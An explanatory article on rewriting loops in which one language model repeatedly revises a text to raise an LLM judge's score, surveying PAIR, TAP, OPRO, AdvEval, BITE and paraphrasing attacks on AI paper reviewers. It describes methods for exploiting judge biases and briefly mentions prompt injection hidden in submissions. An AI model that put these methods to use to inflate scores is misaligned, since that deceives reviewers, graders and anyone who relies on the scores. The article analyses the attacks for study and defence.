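# Language models that rewrite a text repeatedly to raise a language-model judge's score

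## What is a rewriting loop against a language-model judge?

A rewriting loop is a procedure in which one language model, called the attacker model, repeatedly revises a text. A second language model, called the judge, scores each version, and the scores guide the next revision. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. The name "attacker" comes from computer security and fits some uses better than others. A student who has one chatbot polish an essay until another chatbot gives it a 9 is using the same procedure as a company that raises its product's position on a leaderboard this way. In both cases the score goes up, but the text may not be any better.

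### Judges and their two ways of scoring

The usual name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheaper substitute for human ratings of chatbot answers. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so the older automatic metrics, which measure how closely an output resembles a reference answer, do not work on them.

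*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a judge as a function J that takes an evaluation context and returns a probability distribution over a fixed set of labels. In pointwise judging, the context is a question and one answer, and the labels are points on a scale, such as 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, the context is a question and two answers, and the labels are win, tie and lose. Because J returns a distribution, the same text can get a 3 on one call and a 4 on the next.

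In practice, a judge is a language model plus a prompt containing its instructions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyzed nine commonly used judge prompts in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. All nine include an instruction to score or compare, but only five list the criteria to apply, and only one has the model write its own answer first. When a prompt omits the criteria, it is hard to say what would count as a better text.

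Zheng, Chiang and colleagues pointed out that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, while single scores may miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges score the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average severity differed by up to 219 points, although all twelve tracked the human scores about equally well. A score of 700 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it. In pairwise comparison, the order of the two texts can change the verdict, so careful evaluators run every comparison in both orders.

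In a rewriting loop, the judge's mode determines how much information the attacker model gets from each call. A score out of 10 can show partial progress, but a near miss and a hopeless draft get the same verdict of "lose".

Developers use judges to rank chatbots, filter data, and produce the preference data and reward signals used to train other models. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on grading mathematics, describes pairwise comparison as central to collecting preference data, and pointwise scoring as particularly important for reward signals, rubric-based grading and feedback to students. Two large AI conferences, AAAI and ICLR, piloted language-model tools to support peer review in 2025, according to Kaneko's *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). Alibaba Cloud sells a judging service, PAI-Judge, which returns marks from 0 to 10 on five criteria and an overall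 mark.

### The loop, step by step

Published loops differ in detail, above all in how the attacker model turns past scores into better guesses, but most follow this outline:

1. *Start text.* The author supplies a text, and the judge scores it. This score is the baseline.
2. *Candidates.* The attacker model writes one or more new versions. Some loops throw out any version that strays too far from the original meaning.
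3. *Scores.* The judge scores each candidate, once or several times. Where there are several scores, the loop takes their average.
4. *Selection.* The loop keeps the highest scorer, or a small pool of high scorers.
5. *Next round.* The attacker model starts from what the loop kept, and the scores guide its next set of candidates.
6. *Stopping rule.* The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, when the budget runs out, when the score reaches a target, or when it stops rising. The output is usually the best text from any round, which need not come from the last one.

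A round is one pass through candidates, scores and selection, and a query is one call to the judge. Attacks with similar numbers of rounds can use very different numbers of queries. Yang and colleagues allowed their method 25 interactions with the judge over 25 rounds. Kaneko ran 32 rounds, but each round had eight candidates and each candidate received eight scores, which makes 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 queries, about eighty times as many.

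A loop can also fail. Li and colleagues tried one on PAI-Judge, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the attacker. Guided only by the scores, the model repeatedly rewrote a single flawed answer without correcting its errors. The rewriting alone did not produce a stable rise in the score. When the researchers appended long, repetitive, irrelevant text, the scores changed substantially, but they fell as well as rose. This test covered one answer on one platform, so it does not show how often loops fail.

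### What the attacker controls

Li and colleagues describe the attacker as an authorised contributor, such as an exam candidate or someone entering a coding competition, who can change only their own submission. The contributor cannot edit the judge's instructions or its parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour), cannot tamper with the submission in transit, and in pairwise judging cannot see the rival's text. Digital signatures and encryption do not prevent the attack, because the manipulated text does come from the person who signed it. Yang and colleagues also limit the attacker's queries, because calls cost money and providers cap their rate.

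The loop also requires the attacker to see the judge's scores. A website that grades drafts on demand provides them. An author who gets a single final decision cannot run the loop against that judge and can only run it against another judge.

A rewriting loop differs from prompt injection, in which an author plants instructions to the judge inside the text, for instance in white letters on a white page. If the score then rises, the judge has followed the instructions, which shows little about how well it evaluates writing. Kaneko criticises earlier attacks on AI reviewers for confusing this weakness with poor evaluation, and therefore restricts the attacker model to paraphrase. The two techniques can still overlap, because a search that rewards anything that raises the judge's score may drift towards sentences that address the judge directly, unless a rule forbids them.

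Drawing many independent drafts and keeping the one a judge scores highest is also not a rewriting loop, because each round of a loop depends on the results of earlier rounds. Kaneko's experiment gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. Rejected papers in the ICLR conference format averaged 4.2 out of 10 from the AI reviewers, which were models from 2024 and 2025. The average was 4.6 with paraphrasing but no feedback, and between 5.2 and 6.4 with the same number of paraphrases in a loop, depending on the attacker model and whether it saw the whole paper. The comparison is rough because Kaneko does not specify whether the no-feedback score is for the best paraphrase or a typical one.

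### An invented example: the deposit dispute

This example and its scores are invented. A tenant wants a £900 deposit back, and the landlord is keeping it because of a stained carpet. A language-model judge scores the tenant's statement from 1 to 10 for how well its facts and evidence support the claim. The first version reads: "I want my £900 deposit back. The stain on the carpet was there when I moved in. I cleaned everything. The landlord is a greedy man who ignores my messages." The judge gives it 5. The tenant then runs three rounds of rewriting with three candidates in each. Each candidate takes one query to score, so the total is ten queries, including the one for the first version.

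| Round | Edit in the version the loop kept | Scores of the three candidates | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | – | 5 |
| 1 | Adds: "The inventory we both signed on 2 March lists the stain, and I attach a photo from that day." | 5, 5, 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Replaces the sentence about the greedy landlord with: "I looked after this flat for two years as if it were my own." | 6, 6, 7 | 7 |
| 3 | Adds headings and italics, and repeats every point in a closing summary | 7, 7, 8 | 8 |

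The edit in round 1 is a *real improvement*, meaning that it makes the text better by the standard the judge should apply. The claim now rests on a document and a photograph instead of the tenant's word. This assumes that the inventory exists. An attacker model without access to the tenant's papers could write the same sentence, and a judge given only the statement could not check it.

Round 2 adds a sentence that makes the tenant sound careful and decent but provides no new evidence. A human adjudicator might well respond favorably to it. This is *persuasion*, a change that would also win over a competent human reader, whether or not the case is stronger. An invented inventory would also count as persuasion, because it would deceive a careful reader who had no access to the file. Round 2 also cuts an insult that has nothing to do with the carpet, which arguably improves the statement on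 the merits.

In round 3, the rewriting model adds headings and a summary to the tenant's few sentences. If no competent human would give the text a higher mark for this, the edit is a *judge exploit*, a change that raises the judge's score but would not raise a competent human's. The example is realistic. Yang and colleagues found that greater length and more italics were associated with higher scores from all five judges they tested.

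The fourth cause is *selection on noise*, which means picking a candidate that scored highest partly by chance. Suppose the tenant submits the final text four more times, unchanged, and the judge returns 8, 7, 7 and 8, an average of 7.5. If 7 was a fair score for the previous version, half of the last one-point gain was luck. That 7 may also be too high, because the loop picked that version for having the highest score of three.

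### Why the score cannot tell the causes apart

Because the example is invented, we can stipulate what caused each gain. The tenant sees only the scores 5, 6, 7 and 8, and can't tell from them whether each one-point gain came from a document, a pleasant sentence, a heading or chance. A single edit can also raise the score in several ways at once.

Part of a gain in a judge's score can be luck, because judges often give different answers when they are called again on the same text. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open models the same pairs of chatbot conversations three times, with identical instructions. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, returned the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases. Sunkavalli's essay judges varied less. Differences between repeated calls on the same essay made up 7.8 per cent of the total variation in scores.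 Depending on the judge, between 38 and 100 per cent of that share came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Averaging over calls reduces only the part of a gain that comes from luck. If a judge overrates headings, the average of fifty of its scores will still overrate them. In Sunkavalli's essay grading, repeated calls also made the scores more consistent but did not bring them up to human accuracy.

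Telling real improvement from the other causes of a higher score requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. Li and colleagues note that an attack may improve an answer by accident, so they measure the change in quality separately and subtract it from the change in score. Yang and colleagues instead start from answers that are already strong, which leaves less room for real improvement. Neither method fully separates the causes, because the separate measure may be inaccurate and a strong answer can still improve.

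Persuasion and judge exploits are harder still to separate, because the difference depends on how a person would have reacted. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added rhetorical sentences to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, such as a claim that an expert had checked the work, without changing the mathematics. All 14 judges, most of them models from 2024 or earlier, were susceptible, and the average score rose by up to 8 per cent. GPT-4o, the most resistant, still gave scores up to 4.2 per cent higher. The solutions were no better, so the higher scores did not reflect real improvement. The techniques come from research on how people persuade each other, which suggests persuasion. But a competent mathematics teacher would presumably ignore an unsupported remark about an expert, and by that test the added sentence is a judge exploit. The judges' scores cannot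 settle the question without a comparison in which human graders mark the same solutions with and without the added sentences.

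## How does the attacker model learn what to change?

In the deposit example, the tenant's first statement got a 5. That score alone gives an attacker model little idea of what to change. The changes a loop finds, and how fast it finds them, depend on what feedback the judge returns and how much of it the attacker model receives. Published designs use four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the attacker model sees | What it writes | What guides the next round |
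|---|---|---|---|
| Written critique | Its drafts so far and the comments on them | One revised draft | The latest draft, better or not |
| Numerical score | The current text and, in most designs, its score | One or more edited versions | Usually the higher scorers |
| History of scored texts | A list of earlier texts with their scores | Several new texts | The updated list |
| Disagreement between two judges | A list of earlier texts, each with the gap between the two judges' scores | Several new texts | The texts with the widest gaps |

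Some attacks use more than this, such as the probabilities behind a judge's answer or the internal parameters of a similar model. Li and colleagues compared seven search-based attacks on the scoring of machine translations, with a fixed limit on each search. The best one reworked the whole response and used only the judge's replies. Attacks tuned on another model's internal parameters transferred poorly to the four judges. A fixed combination of injected instructions, which involves no learning from the judge, beat all seven.

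### A written critique

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single language model writes a draft, criticises it, and uses the criticism to revise it. The method is relevant here because it shows what a model can do with comments, although it has no separate judge or attacker.

The criticism prompt contains worked examples that steer the model towards comments that point to a particular phrase and propose a remedy. For the tenant's statement, "Nothing supports the claim about the stain, so cite the inventory" would be a better comment than "Be more convincing". The revision prompt contains all the earlier drafts and comments so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback indicates that no more work is needed, and returns the last draft.

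The experiments used GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which have all long been superseded. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to programming, results improved by about 20 percentage points on average, measured partly by people's blind comparisons of the outputs. Most of the gain came in the early rounds. When the task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, then to 46.7 and 49.7 after the next two.

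The comments helped much more on some tasks than on others. In reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 when it revised without any. In making programs faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so most of that result did not depend on comments.

In mathematics the method gained at most 0.2 points. In 94 per cent of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, and a reviser can't repair an error that the critic has missed. When an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gains rose to more than 5 per cent. A rewriting loop that relies on a judge's comments is likewise limited to fixing the faults that the judge notices.

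Returning the last draft is also risky. Madaan and colleagues found that, in tasks such as inventing an acronym, a revision could improve one aspect of a text and damage another. They therefore had the model score each aspect and used the scores to choose the output.

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the method, with the same cycle of feedback and revision, as an example of spending more computation on an answer instead of on training. By 2025 this had become a standard way to describe it. Recent attacks on judges have mostly dropped the critique. The AI reviewers in Kaneko's experiments wrote full reviews with strengths and weaknesses, but the attacker model received only the final ratings. It was allowed only to paraphrase, so a complaint about a missing experiment would have helped it little.

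### A numerical score

When the attacker model sees only a score, the simplest approach is trial and error. Two more systematic versions came in 2023 from automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for inputs that make another model break its own rules.

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, works as a conversation. The attacker model makes an attempt, sees the response and the attempt's score, and tries again with the earlier attempts still in view. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes PAIR as using up to twenty queries. TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, develops several variants of each attempt, discards the unpromising ones and branches again from those that remain. This lets TAP abandon a bad idea that PAIR can get stuck on, but it requires trying more variants.

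In red-teaming, the model under attack and the model that scores the attempt are usually different. In a rewriting loop, the judge is both the target and the scorer, so either structure carries over easily, but neither was built to preserve a text's meaning. When Kaneko ran PAIR on research paper abstracts, three annotators rated how well the rewrites kept the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2. PAIR averaged between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 1.7 or 1.8 for Kaneko's own loop, which discards candidates that stray too far from the original. A text that scores high after an unrestricted loop may therefore make different claims from the original.

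Studies from 2025 and 2026 still use PAIR and TAP as baselines, and some newer attacks keep parts of their structure. BITE, the method of Yang, Hooi and colleagues, keeps a small pool of high-scoring answers and drops the weakest, much like TAP's pruning. But in BITE a statistical routine, rather than a language model, interprets the scores. It tracks which stylistic edits have raised the score and picks the next one, and a helper model makes the edit.

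### A history of texts and scores

A longer record lets the attacker model compare earlier attempts. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design as OPRO, for "Optimization by PROmpting". In its main application, the text to improve is a short instruction, such as "Let's think step by step", which accompanies a set of school mathematics problems. The instruction's score is the percentage of those problems that a second model answers correctly.

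In each round, the first model receives three sample problems and the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from lowest to highest. It is told to write a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The model does this eight times, the second model tries out the eight new instructions, and the best join the list. The process runs for 200 rounds by default.

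Nobody tells the model why some instructions work better, so it has to find the pattern itself. A small numerical test shows how it might do this. Models had to find two hidden numbers by trial and error. When the error fell as the guess changed from (8, 7) to (8, 6) and then to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models tested to try (8, 4) next.

Yang, Wang and colleagues varied the prompt to see which parts of it mattered:

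- Without the scores, the model did worse, even though the order of the list still showed which instructions were better.
- Putting the best instructions last worked better than putting them first or shuffling them. This may be because models tend to imitate what stands near the end of a prompt.
- At low sampling temperatures, the model often repeated one instruction for tens of rounds. At high ones it tended to ignore the list.

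They also asked for 50 instructions at once, without any history. None beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8 per cent on the test problems. The loop found one that scored 76.3 per cent within six rounds of eight instructions each, about the same number of attempts. This is fairly direct evidence that the gain comes partly from the record of earlier scores, not just from trying many versions.

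There is not always a pattern for the attacker to learn. With one of the models, the instruction "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8 per cent and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5, but an instruction that combined the two ideas scored only 49.4. If a judge responds to wording just as erratically, two edits that each raise the score may lower it when combined.

The rewriting model's ability also matters. On a route-planning puzzle with 50 stops, GPT-4's routes were on average 11 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo were 133 per cent longer. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the procedure for 100 rounds with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and with Gemini Pro, and concluded that small models are limited as optimizers. This fits the failed attempt on PAI-Judge, where the attacker was also a small model. These models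 are old, though, and a small model of 2026 may do better.

The design is still in use. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, published in October 2026, treats OPRO as the representative case of a language model that proposes solutions for an outside scorer to evaluate. It also notes that such systems struggle with strict requirements, such as a budget that must add up exactly, because the model either misunderstands the problem or makes errors in carrying out the solution. Kaneko's paraphrasing loop keeps the scored history but shows the attacker model only the candidates from the previous round. An excellent paraphrase from round 5 can therefore still be chosen at the end, but the attacker model doesn't see it when writing in round 7.

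OPRO scores instructions against an answer key, so an instruction can score higher only by leading to more correct answers. In a rewriting loop, the score comes from a judge instead, so a list of earlier attempts and their scores shows the attacker model what the judge rewards.

### Disagreement between two judges

AdvEval uses a second judge to find where the first one goes wrong. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test automatic evaluators of generated text ("NLG" stands for natural language generation). The idea of using feedback to guide revision came from Self-Refine and OPRO, among others. The system has a *generator*, which writes the texts; a *victim* judge, the evaluator under attack; and a *gold* judge, a strong language model that stands in for a human reader.

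AdvEval can search for bad texts that the victim overrates or for good texts that it underrates. An author who wants a higher score corresponds to the search for bad texts, which works as follows:

1. The system starts with a context and a response to it, such as a conversation and the next reply, or an article and its summary.
2. The generator writes new candidates. Its prompt describes the task and lists the ten best earlier candidates with their feedback scores, in ascending order as in OPRO.
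3. The victim judge scores each candidate, and the system converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100.
4. The gold judge scores each candidate eight times on the same scale, and the system takes the average.
5. The system calculates the feedback score and returns it to the generator with the candidate.
6. The loop stops when the feedback score passes a threshold or the rounds run out, and returns the candidate with the highest feedback score.

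The feedback score is

*feedback = victim's score − α × gold judge's score*

where α sets how much weight the gold judge has. Chen and colleagues left it at 1. Suppose the victim gives an excellent reply 95 and the gold judge gives it 90. The feedback is then only 5. A poor reply that gets 85 from the victim and 10 from the gold judge earns 75. Real improvement lowers the feedback unless the victim's score rises by more than the gold judge's. AdvEval therefore seeks exploits by design, whereas an ordinary author just wants a high score and would happily accept one for a better text.

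In one conversation, a restaurant guest asked whether a recommended dish was good. AdvEval's low-quality reply was "I have never had it." In a summarisation task, the system changed the date of a speaker's holiday from later that month to December. Both texts are fluent and contain no trick wording, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would not catch them.

Chen and colleagues tested 12 victim judges on 11 datasets, with 100 examples from each. Four of the datasets are for dialogue, three are for summarization, and four are for generating questions from a passage. Only three of the victims (Baichuan, Vicuna and InstructGPT) are prompted language models. The others are older metrics, some of which count words shared with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues did not search for overrated texts for the four metrics that need a reference.

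An attack counted as a success if the gold judge gave the text less than 30 and the victim's score was more than 40 points higher. Attacks meant to make the victim overrate a text succeeded on average in 92.5 per cent of cases on dialogue, 92.7 per cent on questions and 58.8 per cent on summaries. Against Baichuan and Vicuna on dialogue, the success rate ranged from 73 to 99 per cent. In a smaller test on 50 conversations, InstructGPT overrated a bad reply in 84 per cent of cases, but the opposite attack made it underrate a good reply in only 24 per cent. All these judges date from 2023, so the percentages don't predict how a current judge would do.

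The gold judge can be wrong too. To check it, nine doctoral students labelled 780 texts from AdvEval and two older attacks as good or bad, with three students labelling each text. For AdvEval's texts, the gold judge agreed with the majority in 75 per cent of dialogue cases, 78.3 per cent of summaries and 72 per cent of questions. These figures combine overrated and underrated texts. If the 75 per cent agreement for dialogue also held for overrated replies alone, the success rate of 92.5 per cent would fall to roughly 70 per cent.

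On average, the gold judge agreed with people more often about texts from the two older attacks, which swap individual words, than about AdvEval's texts. This may be only because word swaps can garble sentences, and garbled sentences are easy to recognise as bad. But AdvEval also selects texts partly for their low gold scores, which favours cases where the gold judge is too harsh. Because the attack uses its scores, the gold judge can't serve as a held-out judge. In most of the experiments, the same model was also both the generator and the gold judge, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

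In an experiment relevant to ordinary rewriting loops, Chen and colleagues also removed the gold judge and had the generator use only the victim's score, starting from a random reply. On one set of everyday conversations, the success rate against the smaller Vicuna model fell from 88 to 4 per cent. They report that the victim's score quickly reached the threshold and ended the search. The gold judge apparently seldom rated the resulting texts as clearly bad, probably because writing a sensible reply was the easiest way to raise the victim's score. A loop driven by a judge's score therefore need not end in an exploit, though the experiment provides little evidence about texts that are already good and have no easy improvements left.

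Li and colleagues included AdvEval among the 15 attacks in their 2025 comparison. They also kept the idea of comparing the judge's score with a separate measure of quality, but they do this when they evaluate the results, and most of their attacks do not use it to guide the search.

### One text, or a prompt that writes many

All these loops search for high scores, but they can search for two different things. A rewriting loop normally looks for one text *x* that makes the judge's score *J(x)* as high as possible. Prompt optimisation looks for an instruction *p* that makes a model write high-scoring texts in general. With *n* sample cases *c₁* to *cₙ*, and *M(p, cᵢ)* for the text that model *M* writes when it gets the instruction and case *i*, the aim is to maximise the average

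*(1/n) × [J(M(p, c₁)) + … + J(M(p, cₙ))]*

The tenant in the example optimises one text. A company that writes statements for thousands of tenants could instead collect a hundred old cases, try different instructions for its writing model, and keep the instruction whose statements get the highest average score from the judge. It could then use that instruction for a new tenant without sending the judge any drafts.

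This approach moves the computation to the start. OPRO's main experiment tested each instruction on 3.5 per cent of a set of 7,473 problems, which took about 260 model answers. The best instruction could then be reused. With one of the models, it also beat the standard instructions on two other sets of mathematics problems. It got 95.3 per cent correct on the first set, where the standard instructions got at most 87.5, and 54.3 per cent on the second, where they got at most 48.4.

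An instruction can still fit its sample too closely. Yang, Wang and colleagues often found accuracies 5 to 20 per cent higher on the problems used in the search than on new ones. They suggest using a larger sample or fewer rounds. This overfitting doesn't matter for the tenant with one statement, because no other statement has to benefit. The tenant instead risks choosing a version that scored well by chance.

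The two kinds of search also tend to find different weaknesses. A loop on a single text can raise the score through a quirk, such as a phrase that the judge happens to score highly in that context. An instruction has to work across many cases, so luck and quirks partly cancel out. The remaining gain comes from either better writing or a consistent bias in the judge, such as one towards longer texts.

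The two attacks from 2026 run a separate search for each text, but the approaches are not sharply distinct. As published, BITE starts afresh with every answer. Yang, Hooi and colleagues also imagine a review system shared by many conferences, where an author could learn a judge's preferences over several submissions and carry that knowledge from one text to the next without writing it down as a prompt.

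Prompt optimisation can also help the people who run the judge. Chen and colleagues used it to write the gold judge's instructions for dialogue, working from conversations that people had already rated. Li and colleagues used a similar search to make judges harder to manipulate. They divided the judge's prompt into six components, such as its role, its criteria and the format of the rating, and changed one at a time. The resulting prompt withstood several attacks better than the existing prompts they tested.

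## How far can paraphrasing an abstract raise an AI reviewer's score?

In January 2026 Kaneko published the Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack, in which an attacker model repeatedly rewords a paper's abstract and leaves the methods, results and figures unchanged. If the new abstract keeps the original meaning, a judge that assesses the research should give the paper about the same score. Scores rose considerably in Kaneko's experiments, but it is less clear how much of the rise reflects a fault in the judges.

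### How the attack works

1. The attacker model paraphrases the abstract eight times, without any examples.
2. A filter discards paraphrases that stray from the original meaning or read unnaturally.
3. The program puts each remaining version into the paper's source files and produces a new PDF. The judge reviews the whole paper under the conference's own instructions for reviewers, and the loop takes only the final rating.
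4. The attacker model receives the original abstract and eight earlier paraphrases with their scores, and writes eight new ones that should score higher.
5. After 32 rounds the loop returns the highest scorer from any round.

From the first round of revision onwards, each candidate gets eight scores, and the loop uses their average. A single ICLR rating in Kaneko's setup moves in steps of two points, which is too coarse to show a small gain, but an average of eight ratings can move by a quarter of a point.

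The filter has two conditions. With *x* for the original abstract and *x′* for a candidate, they are

*sim(x, x′) ≥ 0.85* and *PPL(x′) ≤ 1.2 × PPL(x)*

Here *sim* is BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the closest word in the other, using a language model's numerical representations of the words to measure closeness. *PPL* is perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the words of a text lower probabilities. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, the perplexity is *(p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*. The second condition rejects any paraphrase whose perplexity is more than 20 per cent above the original's.

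The pseudocode in Kaneko's appendix differs from this description in two places. First, it compares the paraphrase's perplexity with 1.2 instead of 1.2 times the original's perplexity. A text has a perplexity of 1 only if every word is certain in advance, so a limit of 1.2 would reject nearly every paraphrase, and the experiments presumably used the formula above. Second, it gives the attacker model the eight best candidates from all rounds so far, as in OPRO, and not just those from the previous round.

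Kaneko chose the thresholds and the numbers of candidates, scores and rounds by trying three values of each on a separate set of manuscripts.

### The score gains

Kaneko collected 640 manuscripts, 128 for each of five AI conferences in 2025. Each manuscript used the conference's template but had not been accepted there. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all since replaced by newer models. The same three also served as attacker models, along with two open models, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. The last column of the table gives the range across attacker models.

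| Conference | Scale | Original | Plain paraphrase | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 1–5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.8–3.8 |
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML | 1–5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR | 0–10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI | 1–8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4–5.7 |

The largest rise at ICLR, from 4.2 to 6.4, covers 22 per cent of the scale, the smallest share among the five venues. At NeurIPS, the best attacker model raised the average score by 2.5 points on a scale that spans five. The open models usually gained less, and Qwen 3's gains at ACL and NeurIPS were not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level that Kaneko used.

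Kaneko reports two results per conference for each of the three commercial attacker models, one from runs with the full paper and one from runs with only the abstract. The table's caption most likely has the columns for these results the wrong way round. It labels the left column as the full paper and the right as the abstract alone, but the scores on the right are higher in all 15 pairs, and Kaneko concludes in the text that the full paper works better. The results for the open models, which could not read PDFs and saw only the abstract, are also on the left. The 6.4 therefore most likely came from attacker models that had read the whole paper.

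### Whether the meaning survived

Three doctoral students compared 64 of the rewritten abstracts with the originals. They rated how closely the meaning matched and how natural the rewrite sounded as academic writing, each from 0 to 2. They did the same for plain paraphrases and for abstracts from the red-teaming method PAIR. The table shows the range of the three students' average ratings.

| Method | Same meaning | Naturalness |
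|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 1.5–1.8 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Kaneko's loop | 1.7–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 |
| PAIR | 0.5–0.7 | 1.4–1.6 |

PAIR's abstracts read almost as naturally as the others, so someone reading only the new abstract could easily miss that its claims had changed.

Kaneko's loop changed the meaning no more than plain paraphrasing did, but neither preserved it perfectly. Under the guidelines, a score of 2 meant that every claim and detail was intact, and a 1 meant that some had been changed, added or left out. An average of 1.7 implies that the student saw some change of meaning in 15 to 30 per cent of the abstracts, depending on how many received a 0. A changed claim could explain a large gain in a particular paper's score, and Kaneko does not report the gains separately for abstracts that fully kept their meaning.

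### How much of the gain could be luck

Kaneko included only manuscripts that the judges had scored below half of the maximum. Some of these will have scored low partly by chance, and their scores would tend to rise on a second reading even with no changes to the text, an effect called regression to the mean. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, saw a similar pattern when they rewrote 120 ICLR submissions, some to sound stronger and some to sound weaker. Papers with low initial scores from the AI reviewers tended to gain points and papers with high initial scores tended to lose them, while the direction of the rewriting mattered most clearly in the middle of the range. Regression could account for some or all of the 0.4 points that plain paraphrasing gained at ICLR, and it would also make up part of the loop's gain.

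The loop keeps the best of up to 256 candidates, so it partly selects for lucky scores. If all 256 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest average would be about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean of the averages. Each average covers eight scores, so its standard deviation is smaller than that of a single score by a factor of √8, which is also about 2.8. The winner's score would therefore be too high by about one standard deviation of a single score, or about one point if a judge's ratings of the same ICLR paper typically varied by that much.

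This bias matters only if the published scores are the ones the loop used to choose the winning abstract. Scoring that abstract again would remove the bias. Kaneko reports averages over three runs of the judge but does not say whether those runs came after the search. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since part of it also appeared with judges that had given no feedback.

What the scores show about the effect of feedback depends on whether the 4.6 for plain paraphrasing at ICLR is the score of the best paraphrase or a typical one. If it is the best, luck helped both methods about equally, and the loop's lead of 0.6 to 1.8 points is good evidence that the attacker model learned from the scores. If it is typical, the lead combines the effect of the feedback with the advantage of choosing from 256 versions. Kaneko describes the baseline only as a method that "generates the same number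 of paraphrases" as the loop. Matching the number makes little sense unless the method then picks one of them by score, which favours the first reading. But Kaneko also calls the baseline "simple paraphrasing", and 0.4 points would be a small gain for the best of so many attempts.

### Whether the abstracts were better

The students' ratings show that most of the claims survived, but not whether a competent reader would have preferred the new version, because the students did not rate quality. They could have found two abstracts identical in meaning and still thought one much clearer, and reviewers may legitimately reward clarity. An attacker model that had read the whole paper could also have stated the paper's contribution more accurately than the author did.

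Kaneko compares the judges' scores with those in real reviews, which ICLR publishes. On the original manuscripts, the judges scored on average 0.4 points lower than the human reviewers. They scored 0.1 points higher with plain paraphrases, and 0.9 to 1.9 points higher after repeated rewriting to raise the score, depending on the attacker model. Kaneko concludes that the attack produces inflated scores that do not match those of actual reviewers.

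The human reviewers, however, had read the original abstracts. If the rewriting had improved the papers, human scores for the new versions would have risen too, but the comparison would still show the same gap. The starting point of −0.4 is also hard to interpret, because a sample of papers with low judge scores will contain many that the judges underrated. Fresh human reviews of the rewritten papers would have been a better test. In an experiment in *APRES* (2026), which describes an automatic system for revising papers, most of the blind readers preferred the revised version in 287 of 364 pairs. Those were different revisions, so the result doesn't show that Kaneko's abstracts improved, but it shows that people as well as judges can prefer a language model's rewrite.

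Kaneko also used a program that classifies text as positive or negative to check the tone of the judges' reviews, and found little connection between the size of a paper's gain and any change in tone. Larger gains went with reviews that differed more in content from the original review, and the reviews became slightly less predictable in their wording. Kaneko suggests that the new abstract changes the words the judge generates, and that these changes carry over into the score. The weak link between tone and score counts against the idea that the judge scored papers higher because they were better presented, but the link would also be weak if much of the gain were luck.

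When Kaneko paraphrased a winning abstract once more, the score lost part of its gain. A gain from explaining the research more clearly should mostly survive another paraphrase, so this loss also suggests that part of the gain came from the exact wording or a lucky score.

### Tests on newer judges

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested a similar attack on two newer judges, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Its main results cover 80 rejected papers, half written by people and half by AI systems. The loop again changed only the abstract, about 3.5 per cent of the text, and ran for just five rounds. The judge then reviewed the original and new versions eight times each, so the final scores did not come from the search.

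They tried three ways of rewriting the abstract: paraphrasing it without changing the meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's claims. They counted an attack as a success if the average score rose and a statistical test on the two sets of eight reviews gave a probability below 5 per cent that chance would produce such a rise. When they took the best strategy for each paper, the attack succeeded for about 38 per cent of papers. Chance alone would produce at most about 15 per cent, since each of the three strategies has a 5 per cent chance of a false success. So changing the abstract can raise a newer judge's score for some papers.

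On a looser definition, which counts any rise in the average as a success, the success rate was above 60 per cent. That figure is much less informative because, if rewriting had no effect, the original and its three rewrites would be equally likely to get the highest average, and at least one rewrite would beat the original for up to 75 per cent of papers.

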